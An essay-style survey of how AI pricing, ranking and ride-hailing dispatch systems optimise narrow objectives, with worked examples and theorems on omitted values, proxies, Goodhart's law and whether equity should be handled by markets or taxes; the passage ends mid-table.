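# Market optimisation by AI systems and the values left out of the objective

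## What the software optimises and what it leaves out

Market optimisation by AI systems is the use of software to set prices, rank goods and people, and match buyers with sellers in order to maximise some measurable quantity. Retailers, airlines, job boards, holiday-rental sites and ride-hailing companies all use it, usually to maximise revenue, clicks, bookings, hires or completed trips, which they can count by the minute. Critics worry about what these counts leave out, chiefly equity (fairness in how gains, losses and opportunities fall across people and groups), human rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and long-term stability (a market's ability to keep working over years and through shocks). The economist Maximilian Kasy states this worry in its most general form in *The Political Economy of AI* (2024). He starts from the premise that AI systems maximise a single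 measurable objective while the people around them have many conflicting ones, so that almost any such system produces winners and losers.

### Prices, rankings and matches

Companies have used software to set prices for decades. AI helps it predict demand and estimate how a different price would change sales and profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026). Dynamic pricing can vary a price with time, place and demand, as with air fares. Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, uses data about the individual shopper. The objective is usually profit. In one of Kasy's examples, the software tries several prices and learns which one earns the most profit. But companies also set prices to draw in shoppers or clear unsold stock, and about half of the US price changes that the data company Decodo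 tracked in 2025 were cuts. In a survey of more than 2,200 business leaders, 28% said they used AI for real-time price optimisation.

Platforms use ratings and rankings to judge quality. *High Precision Audience Expansion via Extreme Classification in a Two-Sided Marketplace* (2026) describes how Airbnb, a rental marketplace with more than 8 million active listings, has a few hundred milliseconds to produce a list of those "most likely to be booked". *JourneyFormer* (2026) describes how engineers train a ranking model for the same site. They label a listing 1 if the guest books it within seven days of the search and 0 if not, and train the model to rank the 1s above the 0s. Most recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products a person sees, are built around some form of engagement, though *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) adds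 that they use many other signals.

In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) use a small example to explain why the US ride-hailing company Lyft does not simply match each rider with the closest driver. A rider is two minutes from driver A and three from driver B. A moment later, a second rider requests a trip, five minutes from A and ten from B. Sending A to the first rider and B to the second takes 12 minutes of driving to pickups in total. Swapping the drivers takes 8, but the first rider waits one minute longer. Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds and assigns drivers to them together. Each possible pair of rider i and driver j gets a weight w(i,j), which measures how good the match would be. The software sets a(i,j) to 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and maximises the sum of w(i,j) × a(i,j), with at most one driver per rider and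 one rider per driver.

The firm has to express its goals through the weights. At DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, the dispatch software repeats the calculation every two seconds. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software estimates, for each pair, the probabilities that the driver will accept, that either side will cancel and that the trip will be completed, then combines them into the weight. Such firms also consider more than revenue. *GenMatch* (2026), also from DiDi, evaluates dispatch by answered orders, completed orders, pickup time and transaction value, and acknowledges that "no single metric fully characterizes dispatch quality". *EXHOLD* (2026) makes driver income a primary measure alongside completed trips.

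In the newest kind of matching, AI agents shop and negotiate for people. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early evidence of systematic bias in the agents' choices and of lopsided bargains when no mechanism determines who gets what.

### Objectives, proxies and constraints

Lyft's formula contains an objective and constraints. The objective is the quantity the software maximises, in this case total weight. A constraint, such as one rider per driver, is a limit the software must respect no matter how much breaking it would increase the objective. Designers have a good deal of freedom in deciding which values go in each. *HCRide* (2025), a research design for dispatch, includes fairness among passengers in the objective and treats drivers' preferences as a constraint.

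A proxy is a measurable quantity that goes into the objective in place of what people care about. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from the textbook on fairness by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, calls many proxies targets of convenience because the data were easy to get. Police departments, for example, have records of arrests but no full record of crimes. Engagement is also a proxy. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out that people reply to things out of anger and watch addictive videos out of temptation. What people do is therefore an uncertain guide to their welfare as they see it. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for the difficulty of inferring what is good for people from their behaviour, and complain that algorithms often "predict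 one thing while hoping for another".

An omitted value is something people care about that the objective leaves out. It is easily confused with a bad proxy, and a case in the textbook chapter shows the difference. A healthcare system used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care by predicting their costs. The algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because they cost less than equally sick patients of other races. The usual explanation is that cost was a poor proxy for need, a problem that better data would fix. But perhaps the healthcare system simply wanted to spend less. In that case, cost suited its goal, and the omitted value was the patients' health, which better data would not add to the goal.

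### How a value drops out

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes three steps by which a value gets into a recommender system: people identify the outcome, turn it into a metric, and use the metric to change what the system does. Things can go wrong at each step.

Often nobody measures the value that the software leaves out. Airbnb welcomed its first guests in 2007 but didn't launch Project Lighthouse, its tool for measuring racial disparities, until 2020. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that in 2021 guests whom the company perceived as Black got the stay they tried to reserve 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests it perceived as white. There was presumably also a gap before Airbnb began measuring it.

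A company may also leave a value out of the objective but measure it and pursue it in other ways. The ranking target in *JourneyFormer* is bookings, with no term for the racial gap. Airbnb worked on the gap separately, for instance by letting more guests use Instant Book, which needs no approval from the host. By 2023 the gap had fallen from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, and success rates had risen for every group. These are the company's own figures and they have no comparison group, so they cannot establish which change produced these results.

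A value can also be in the objective but have too little weight to matter. The textbook chapter notes that designers usually add several goals into one composite score, which rarely gets much debate. A small weight can have exactly the same effect as no weight, as the example below shows.

Equity, human rights and long-term stability are especially likely to be left out of the objective. Equity is hard to measure because the relevant facts are often missing from the data. Fortune (2022) reported that Airbnb had to infer race from first names and profile photos. Harms to rights often fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the data broker Mobilewalla collected location data showing people's visits to clinics and places of worship and sold it for advertising. Rights should be constraints on the optimisation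 rather than terms in a sum, because in a sum a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a breach, which rights are meant to prevent.

Damage to stability takes time to appear. Airbnb's booking label covers the next seven days, and DiDi's live test of *ProfiLLM* ran for 14 days, so a harm that takes a year to develop would appear in neither. After demand collapsed in the pandemic, Lyft concluded that its algorithms had to withstand shocks better, according to Azagirre and colleagues. The objective of its redesigned matching now includes an estimate of drivers' future earnings.

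### Ten trips and two drivers

Suppose a platform has ten trips to give out and two drivers free to take them. Driver A completes 95% of the trips the platform sends and driver B completes 90%. Giving each driver five trips yields 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.90 = 9.25 expected completions, while giving all ten to A yields 9.5. Software that maximises expected completions therefore gives A every trip. The platform gains a quarter of a trip, or 2.7%, and B, who is nearly as reliable, loses all income from the batch.

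The result is so extreme because every trip is worth 0.05 more with A, however many trips A already has. Measuring driver income would not help B either if the platform considers only the total, because with equal pay per completed trip, that total also rises by 2.7%.

The company could add equity to the objective by subtracting a penalty, λ, for each trip of difference between the drivers. Giving all ten trips to A then scores 9.5 − 10λ, while the even split still scores 9.25. If λ is below 0.025, B still gets nothing, although the company could truthfully state that its objective includes equity. If λ is above 0.025, the best split jumps to five trips each. A constraint behaves more predictably. If each driver must get at least three trips, the best split is seven for A and three for B, with 9.35 expected completions, 1.6% below the maximum.

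In practice, B would get work in a busy hour because A can't be in two places at once, so the example really describes a quiet period with drivers waiting. Otherwise it is fairly close to practice. DiDi's weights are based on predicted completion, and in its live test *ProfiLLM* raised transaction value by 0.47% and completions by 0.33%, so a 2.7% gain would be large. A dispatcher could avoid favouring A by ignoring the difference between the drivers. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) models a dispatcher that assumes every driver is equally likely to accept, "for fairness or simplicity". If the dispatcher made the same assumption about completion rates, A and B would tie.

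Rankings produce the same effect. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men on top. People pay less attention to lower positions, and under the standard formula for exposure, 1/log₂(1 + position), the men average 0.71 and the women 0.39, although their average relevance differs by 0.03. The paper describes this as 30% less exposure for the women, which is roughly the absolute difference; relative to the men, it is 45% less. Singh and Joachims propose choosing the most useful ranking among those that satisfy a chosen definition of fairness.

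### What software adds to an old problem

Markets run by people neglect these values too. According to an FTC staff blog, American store clerks frequently charged Black customers more, which was part of the appeal of the mail-order catalogues that began in the 1870s. In that case the impersonal system was better. Companies have always tried to maximise profits, as PBS News' *How companies are using AI to make you spend more money* (2026) observes, and only the tools are new. It is therefore more useful to compare software with the people who would otherwise do the job.

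The most obvious difference is speed. Dispatch software that runs every two seconds leaves no time for anyone to notice that a driver has had no work since morning. Small biases also add up at scale, and DiDi collected 44.3 million dispatching records from one small city in 38 days. Targeting has also become finer. In January 2025, FTC staff found that retailers could tailor prices using a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements, although the staff published only hypothetical examples to protect trade secrets.

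Uniformity is probably the least obvious difference. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers AI agents that buy on people's behalf with imperfect knowledge of what those people want. In a large market, the agents' mistakes don't harm the overall result if they are independent and average out to zero. But many copies of similar software tend to make the same mistake, which researchers call monoculture. Ten human dispatchers would have different opinions of driver B, and some would send a trip. People can also notice what a form has no room for. The textbook chapter describes an assessment for state-funded care that recorded an amputee as having no foot problems.

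However, people can at least read and argue over an explicit objective, whereas a committee's priorities may never become known. Software can also be less biased than the people it replaces. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models algorithms that learn from past hiring decisions and finds that they can remove human bias if those decisions were noisy enough, but otherwise preserve or worsen it. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues set out assumptions under which algorithms strictly reduce discrimination compared with human decision makers.

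The claim to test is that a value will suffer, and more than it would with people in charge, when three conditions hold: the software optimises an objective that omits the value, further gains in the objective come at the value's expense, and no constraint, law or separate effort protects it. Mathematicians have proved versions of this claim for idealised systems, and some economists reply that markets shouldn't be responsible for equity in the first place, but neither point settles how often the conditions hold in practice.

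The claim would be weaker if omitted values usually held steady or improved as the objective rose, or if human decision makers in the same market did as badly or worse. It would also be weaker if the harm persisted after designers gave the omitted value serious weight in the objective, since that would suggest a different cause. Evidence that the harm can be repaired with little loss of efficiency is harder to classify. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) presents a simplified model in which maximising engagement deprives users of a good deal of benefit, and a different policy recovers most of it with a minuscule loss of engagement. If real platforms resemble that model, omission does serious harm, but very little of that harm is necessary for efficiency.

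## Mathematical models of an incomplete objective

Employers can only reward what they can measure, so they faced the problem of incomplete objectives long before AI researchers did. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention the incident in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. AI researchers later applied similar reasoning to software and proved that, under certain assumptions, it will reduce every value missing from its objective as far as it can. The proof is short and correct, so the debate is about its assumptions.

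### Paying for the measurable task

In 1991, people were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while opponents thought it would make them neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output, and decides how much effort to put into each task. Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth m to the employer in the measured task and u in the unmeasured one, and each extra unit of measured effort displaces k units of unmeasured effort. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is

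α = m − k × u

With m and u both at 1 and k at 0.5, the employer should pay a bonus of 0.5, half of what the measured work is worth. But k can also be negative, for example if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning. With k at −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, because rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one.

In the extreme case, a contractor is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worthless. Suppose the contractor is happy to work ten hours without a bonus, and the value of the job is the hours spent on punctuality multiplied by the hours spent on detail. On a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the hours are split and agrees to the owner's request for five of each, so the job is worth 25. If the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, however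 small, all the hours go into punctuality and the job is worth nothing. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why so many real contracts pay only a fixed wage. They also point out that employers who can't measure performance well tend to rely on rules about what workers may do, which are constraints in the sense used here.

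The fixed wage works because people will do a certain amount of good work without a reward. Ranking software does not optimise for a value missing from its objective, so the remedy applies only in part. A designer can weaken the reward for the measurable goal, but also needs some other way to account for the missing value.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that an AI system's objective resembles a contract, and that both have gaps for much the same reasons. They suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than engineers could give it, because courtesy to other drivers is much harder to reward.

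A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out to be rotten. People who write contracts can't foresee every circumstance, and covering those they do foresee takes time and money. They leave out some terms because no court could verify them. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Designers of AI systems likewise overlook side effects, save on engineering effort, have goals that no known technique can teach to a machine, and expect to revise the objective later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should treat gaps as normal and plan for them.

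Incomplete contracts work because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for every box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

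This is one reason why replacing a person with software can do harm even when the instructions stay the same. But custom can also fill gaps in instructions badly, as it did when American store clerks charged Black customers more. The difference between a person and software also depends on the kind of software. A ranking model trained on bookings learns only what predicts bookings, while a shopping agent built on a language model may well have learned what its instructions leave unsaid, because language models pick up a good deal about law and custom from human writing.

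### How omitted values reach their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) states this worry as a theorem. In its model, L attributes describe everything about the world that people care about, and people's utility rises with each attribute. Increasing any attribute uses more resources, and only states that stay within the available resources are feasible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

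The designer can't write down all L attributes, so the software gets a proxy that depends on only some of them and rises with each of those. The software then changes the world step by step, within the budget, until the proxy is as high as possible.

The theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose the software has reached the highest possible proxy score while some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy score. Spending those resources on an attribute that the proxy does include would then raise the score while staying within the budget, so the old score can't have been the highest. The argument applies even if the omitted attribute doesn't get in the way of the objective, as long as it uses something that could serve the objective.

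Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers choose A + B as the proxy.

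Suppose the feed starts diverse and healthy but earns little, with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. Its utility is 16, and the squares sum to 100. The table shows what happens if the software raises A and B together and takes the resources equally from C and D.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
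| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation first raises utility to 20, the highest the budget allows, because the feed started with too little revenue and engagement. After that, further gains in the proxy lower utility, which falls to 14.1 when C and D reach zero. Near the end, utility falls by 12% while the proxy rises by 1%, from 14 to 14.1. A company therefore can't conclude from a small gain in its metric that little else has changed.

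The loss in this example is bounded. People end up 1.9 below where they started and 5.9 below the best they could have had, and further optimisation of A + B cannot make them worse off. Whether they lose or gain depends on the starting point. A feed with all four attributes at 1 has a utility of 4, and the same software would raise it to 14.1, even though the omitted attributes would still fall to zero.

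A second theorem gives two conditions under which maximising the proxy eventually pushes utility below any level we name. The first is that, for every level of utility, the affordable states that reach it form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads either to a state that people can't afford or to one they value less than that level. This condition tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute brings less utility or costs more. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

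The philosopher Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that shows how much the second condition matters. People care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), utility is x + y, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. The proxy is happiness alone. If beauty can't go below zero, software that maximises the proxy stops with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Without that limit, lowering y from 0 to −10 frees just enough resources to raise x to about 4.32. The software gives up 10 units of beauty for 0.07 of happiness and then keeps lowering y, so utility keeps falling forever.

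Neth objects that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm. In the version where beauty stops at zero, a world that starts with x and y at 2 sees its utility rise from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of utility with a lowest possible value, and optimisation can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

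Neth proposes a simpler condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the content example, a feed with no diversity, or one with no well-being, could still reach a utility of 17.3 if the other three attributes were equal, which is above the starting 16. Actual Balance therefore fails, but people still end up worse off because the software removes diversity and well-being together.

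I think Neth's condition is more useful for markets than the theorem about unlimited loss, because most of what people care about in a market has some lower limit.

A driver can't earn less than nothing from fares, for example. We can't use the mathematics alone to determine whether life at that limit would be worse than it is now, however many extra trips the platform completed. That important question depends on facts and moral judgments about the particular market.

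### Proxies that mention everything

Neth also questions whether real proxies resemble those in the theorem, which leave out some of what people value. A designer might instead include everything people value but simplify how the values combine, for instance by giving two values equal weight when one matters more. The composite scores that many platforms use are closer to this. The theorem doesn't cover them, because it predicts a fall in omitted attributes and they omit none.

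In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case using "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every attribute people care about but may weigh the attributes differently from how people do. Maximising such a proxy leads to a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. There are usually many such states, and some may be terrible. They prove that some tradeoff proxy leads to the worst of them when the set of feasible states is bounded.

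Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant. Its objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. If the trade-off between them is wrong, it can still spend the whole budget on cheap ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

The content example shows how much errors in the weights matter. Suppose the designers include all four attributes but give A and B twice the weight of C and D. The software settles with A and B at about 6.3 and C and D at 3.2, for a utility of 19, only 5% below the best. If A and B get ten times the weight, utility ends at 15.5, which is below the starting 16 and not much better than the 14.1 from leaving C and D out altogether. Under the worst tradeoff proxy, the software puts everything into a single attribute and utility falls to 10. That is lower than when two attributes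 were omitted, so a complete list of values guarantees very little by itself.

However, Cross and colleagues prove only that bad proxies exist, not that designers are likely to choose one, and they acknowledge that some of the proxies in their proofs are unnatural. In another of their examples, software that controls two railway switches rates three of the four possible settings as people do, but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. A designer would be very unlikely to make exactly that mistake. The calculation above suggests that in markets, moderate errors in the weights do moderate harm, and a token weight does almost as much harm as none.

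### Where the result fails

The proof depends on a trade-off between the omitted value and the objective, which does not always exist. If drivers who earn a decent income cancel fewer trips, software that maximises the number of completed trips can increase that number by protecting drivers' income, provided it can detect the connection. This corresponds to a negative k in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Airbnb's Instant Book may be another example, since it makes booking easier and also removes the host's chance to turn a guest away.

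Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, represents the relationship between a proxy and a social goal as an angle. At 0 degrees they coincide. At 60 degrees, effort that serves only the proxy contributes half as much to the goal as to the proxy (the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5), so a good enough proxy still does some good even when everyone games it. At 90 degrees such effort contributes nothing to the goal, and beyond that it does damage. In Braganza's simulations of competing people or firms, how far practices drift towards the proxy depends on this angle and on how much the competitors care about the goal for its own sake. Software has no such motivation, so the quality of the proxy matters more.

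Weak optimisation can also avoid the harm. In the content example, engagement and utility rise together until the proxy reaches 10, after which utility falls as engagement keeps rising. Someone who saw only the first stage might reasonably conclude that engagement is a good measure of what people want. This is a version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

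*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a more general model of AI systems with a fixed, imperfect objective. Under its assumptions, a system that acts at random does little harm, while an extremely capable one causes a catastrophe. Limiting a system's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose from the best actions, say the top 10%, instead of always taking the very best one.

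It is hard to know when to stop optimising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that designers can't locate in advance the point beyond which more optimisation does harm. The paper is about general-purpose AI and the danger of losing control of it, which is a very different case from a dispatch system. A ride-hailing company can monitor drivers' incomes and reverse a change that reduces them. But this works only if someone measures the omitted value and the harm appears before it becomes hard to undo.

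A third way to prevent the loss is to set a hard lower limit on the omitted attributes. The theorem predicts that an omitted attribute will fall to its minimum, so raising the minimum raises the level at which the attribute ends up. If C and D may not go below 3, the software stops with A and B at 6.4, and utility is 18.8. The best limit is 5, which produces the maximum utility of 20. A limit of 7 would leave the feed unchanged, with utility at 16, and prevent the improvement along with the harm. Whoever sets the limit therefore largely determines the result, as in the example of the two drivers. The trials discussed later examine how well such limits work in practice.

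Users, drivers and advertisers can often leave, which imposes a limit that the theorem doesn't include. If users desert the feed once C and D fall below 3, revenue will fall too, and software that can predict this will stop lowering them at about 3. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the real example of Google's software labelling photos of Black people as gorillas, which offended widely shared values and probably hurt the company with its users, investors, advertisers and employees. They suggest basing software's rewards partly on such wider consequences, for instance by rewarding a photo-tagging system for the size of the network and the absence of bad publicity.

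This protection keeps conditions just good enough to stop people from leaving, which may not be very good if they have nowhere else to go. It does nothing for people who were never part of the market, such as the neighbours of a holiday rental. It can even backfire if riders switch to whichever app is cheapest, because a platform that pays its drivers more may lose customers to one that pays them less. The protection also depends on the software optimising over a long enough period to connect how people are treated now with whether they leave next year.

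Companies revise their objectives, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how designers could revise the proxy by repeatedly calculating each attribute's sensitivity and including the most sensitive attributes. Sensitivity is the extra utility from spending a little more of the budget on an attribute. In the content example, it is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start it is 0.5 for A and B and 0.07 for C and D, so A + B is the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. The method is guaranteed to work only if the software doesn't waste resources and doesn't move too fast for people to react.

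Neth replies that designers who could measure every attribute and its effect on utility wouldn't need a proxy. A more modest rule is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that may be hard to tell, because harm can take time to appear and a recession or a new competitor might be responsible for it. In markets, the designers may also not want to stop. The theorem treats the designer's utility and everyone's utility as the same, but a company whose revenue is still rising at row five of the table has little reason to go back to row three.

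### When software misreads behaviour

The problems described so far come from values that the objective leaves out or underweights. Kleinberg and colleagues describe another, the inversion problem, which arises when the real goal depends on a mental state that behavioural data don't directly measure. It can cause harm even when the designers centre the objective on people's preferences and have excellent data on what people do.

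They imagine a "smart pantry" that observes what its owner eats, learns the owner's preferences and keeps the kitchen stocked. The manufacturer makes its money by selling the appliance and doesn't profit from food sales. Suppose the owner eats crisps every evening out of habit and wishes the crisps weren't there. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat crisps, and buys more. Its data and predictions are accurate, but it treats what the owner eats as evidence only of what the owner wants, when eating also depends on what is within reach.

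The problem also arises when software learns from experts rather than consumers. Kleinberg and colleagues consider software that learns to read medical scans from radiologists' diagnoses. It predicts what a radiologist would decide in the moment, but patients would be better served by what the radiologist would conclude on reflection. Experts get tired and make systematic errors, and the software learns these errors. A hiring tool that learns from recruiters' hurried decisions would presumably have the same defect.

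More data of the same kind may not help. Two people might each open a video app ten times a day, one enjoying every visit and the other regretting seven of them. Their records would be identical, so software that relies only on those records must treat them the same, however many years of data it has. If it takes visits as a sign of enjoyment, it will misjudge everyone like the second person.

Researchers can make progress by assuming something about how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model of people who may have false beliefs and give too much weight to immediate rewards. The model estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their movements through a simple grid world. A few actions often fit several explanations, so the model assigns a probability to each. This is more realistic than assuming that people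 always choose what they want, but the conclusions depend on which biases the modeller thought to include.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Human bias in algorithm design* that designers need psychology as well as better algorithms. Greater accuracy could even make matters worse, since software that predicts impulses more precisely can also cater to them better.

Misreading can also defeat an attempt to add an omitted value to the objective. Suppose a platform that has left out users' welfare adds a welfare term based on the time people spend with each post. If that time reflects compulsion as much as enjoyment, the new term will change very little. When harm persists after designers give an omitted value serious weight, misreading is one of the first explanations to check. Researchers have tested for it in the field with job recommendations, which a later section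 covers.

One remedy is to ask people what they want, or to give them time to think before they choose. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI could act as a thought partner that helps each person do this. They see this as a way around an old dilemma in behavioural economics, in which leaving people alone does nothing about their mistakes but nudging everyone towards the same choice ignores their differences. Such a tool would still need an objective of its own, and a maker who earned money from choices people regret would have a reason to leave out what people want on reflection.

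## Economic and moral arguments about where equity belongs

Many economists would leave equity out of the objective. They think markets should maximise the total gains from trade, and governments should then share out those gains through taxes and benefits. If they are right, there is nothing wrong with a pricing or matching system that ignores equity, and people who dislike the results should campaign for different taxes. But the argument only works if governments actually make the transfers.

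### Maximise first, redistribute afterwards

The simplest version relies on the second welfare theorem. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. According to the theorem, under ideal conditions a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing money or property before trading starts and then leaving the market alone. On this view, if driver B in the ten-trip example has too little income, the government should give B money and let the software give A the trips.

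Real governments don't know how much each person could earn, so they tax what people do earn, which discourages work. If driver A completed 9.5 trips and paid B the fares from 4.6 of them, both would earn slightly more than under an even split. But A would be driving ten trips for the income from 4.9, and might prefer to stay at home. This might suggest that society should redistribute partly through taxes and partly through the rules of each market, so that neither does too much damage.

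*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) argues that it is better to redistribute through income tax than through legal rules. The reasoning applies equally well to a rule for setting prices or dispatching drivers. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax, and a legal rule that favours the poor takes another 1% of their income. They keep 69 cents of each extra dollar. If the government scraps the rule and raises the tax to 31%, they still keep 69 cents, so they work as much as before and the poor can receive as much as before. The switch also removes the waste the rule caused, for instance by making rich people take excessive care to avoid accidents.

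In their longer example, incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. An efficient accident rule costs everyone $1,000, while an inefficient one costs from $500 for the poorest to $2,000 for the richest, with an average of $1,250. The government can switch to the efficient rule, pay the poorest $500 more, tax the richest $1,000 more, and adjust in proportion for everyone in between. Everyone is then as well off as under the inefficient rule, and the government has $250 per person left over.

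Taxes also have the practical advantages of reaching the whole population and depending on income itself, whereas a market rule affects only the people in that market, some of whom will be richer than their role in it suggests. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, add that price changes often cancel a rule's effect. For example, if a law made a ride-hailing company pay drivers more per trip, more people might sign up to drive until each driver had fewer trips and earned about as much per hour as before.

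Atkinson and Stiglitz proved a related theorem in 1976, which *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) uses as its benchmark. If people differ only in how much they can earn, and how much they work doesn't affect which goods they prefer, a well-designed income tax can do all the redistribution worth doing. Under these conditions, changing the price of any particular good is at best redundant.

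### What happens to the £25

Suppose a richer person would gain 4 units of wellbeing from a good and lose 0.1 units for every pound spent, while a poorer person would gain 10 units and lose 1 unit per pound. The richer person would pay up to £40 and the poorer person up to £10, so at any price between £10 and £40 the good would go to the richer person. Software that used only these bids would rate the richer person's demand four times as high, although the poorer person would benefit two and a half times as much from the good.

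A seller could charge the richer person £25 for the good and give the money to the poorer one. Both would be better off than if the good were taken off the market and given to the poorer person.

| | Richer person | Poorer person |
|---|---|---|
| Give the good to the poorer person | 0 | 10 |
| Sell it for £25 and give the poorer person the money | 1.5 | 25 |
| Sell it for £25 and keep the money | 1.5 | 0 |

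The second row is a simple example of the economists' case. Critics of markets tend to compare the first row with the third, while defenders compare the first with the second. If the seller is as well off as the richer buyer, the £25 is worth 2.5 units to the seller, and the third row totals 4 units, compared with 10 in the first. The poorer person needs at least £10 of the £25 to benefit as much from the sale as from the good itself.

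The economist Martin Weitzman (1977) accepted in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective* that some combination of prices and transfers can always beat rationing in principle, but found this unhelpful for policy because "the necessary compensation is practically never paid". One partial solution is to give people rations they can sell. If the poorer person receives the good and may resell it for £25, the outcome in the second row comes about without involving the tax authorities.

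A defender of the tax approach could fairly reply that nobody needs to compensate each loser from each price change, as long as taxes and benefits keep the overall distribution of income acceptable. That seems reasonable when losses are small and scattered, since most people will lose in one market and gain in another. It is less convincing when the same group of workers keeps losing, or when the losers live in one country, the shareholders who gain live in another, and no tax authority covers both.

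Kaplow and Shavell also considered the objection that legislatures redistribute too little. They doubted that courts could redistribute much more without legislators noticing, and presumably reversing it. This reply applies less to a company, which can change its own dispatch rule without asking a legislature.

The argument also assumes that the market maximises total gains, whereas companies maximise their own. Suppose the seller has two copies of the good, which cost nothing to make, and must charge everyone the same price. Selling one copy at £40 earns more than selling two at £10, so the second copy goes to waste. With personalised pricing, the seller can charge one person £40 and the other £10. Both now get the good, which is efficient, but the seller takes the entire gain, so neither buyer is better off than without the good. A later section covers the evidence on who pays more under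 such pricing.

### Prices, rations and need

Weitzman set the money aside and asked which system gets a scarce good to the people who need it most. In his model, people buy more if they need the good more and less if each dollar matters more to them. The ideal allocation is what everyone would buy if incomes were equal. The market departs from it because incomes differ, and an equal ration departs from it because needs differ. Measuring each failure by the average squared distance from the ideal, he found that

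advantage of prices = variation in demand due to need − variation in demand due to income

Suppose there are four people and 20 units of the good. Ideally, the two people with high need would get 7 units each and the two with low need would get 3 each. In each pair, one person is richer than the other.

| | Ideal | Equal ration | Market, small income gap | Market, large income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
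| High need, richer | 7 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
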